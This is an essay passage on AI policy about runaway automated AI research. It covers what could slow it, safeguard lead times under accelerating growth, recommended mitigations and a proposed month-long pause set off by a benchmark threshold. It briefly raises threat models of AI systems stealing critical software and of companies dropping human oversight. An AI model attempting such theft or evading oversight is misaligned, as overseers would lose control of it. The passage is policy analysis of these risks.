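Someone who expects AI progress to limit itself should be able to say what will slow it. If it is the growing difficulty of research, σ has to rise faster than the benefits of automation. A shortage of computers may slow progress only temporarily. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, such a shortage can limit which systems developers are able to run and still not lower *R*, so progress could pick up again once new data centres open. Human review could also slow progress, but companies can remove it, and Chan and colleagues warn that they might forgo oversight because of its cost.

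SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports on an open letter requesting these tools, signed by 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The tools don't exist yet, and nobody can count on them to stop a runaway process until someone has built and tested them.

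*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and would come too late if work began only once the dangerous capabilities had arrived. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to set up and the relevant capability doubles every six months. Work must then begin by the time the capability reaches a sixteenth of the dangerous level. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the four doublings take less than 18 months, and the safeguard arrives about six months late. Starting work at a point based on today's doubling time is therefore too late if growth is hyperbolic.

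*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Cundy, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four safeguards for when AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development. One is that developers should secure their critical software against theft, including theft by AI systems, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. Acting on the possibility is sensible, because waiting for proof would use up the time available to prepare. But a company and a regulator could disagree about whether "significantly" applies, so the trigger for the safeguards would work better if it were tied to a measurement.

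In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a more definite trigger. Technical benchmarks would define a threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause the development of the most advanced AI for a month and convene an international convention. A benchmark threshold can't show whether *R* is above 1, but it may still be a good trigger if the danger depends mainly on what AI can do. A month might be long enough to agree on a plan, though not to build safeguards that take years.

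A month's pause in response to a false alarm would delay useful products and research, and might let competitors elsewhere catch up. Waiting too long could cause irreversible damage. People who disagree about how likely AI progress is to stall may therefore disagree about the pause, but they have less reason to disagree about preparations they could abandon with little loss. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends emergency plans for extreme progress and faster decision-making in government. These would let governments wait longer for evidence before they have to act.
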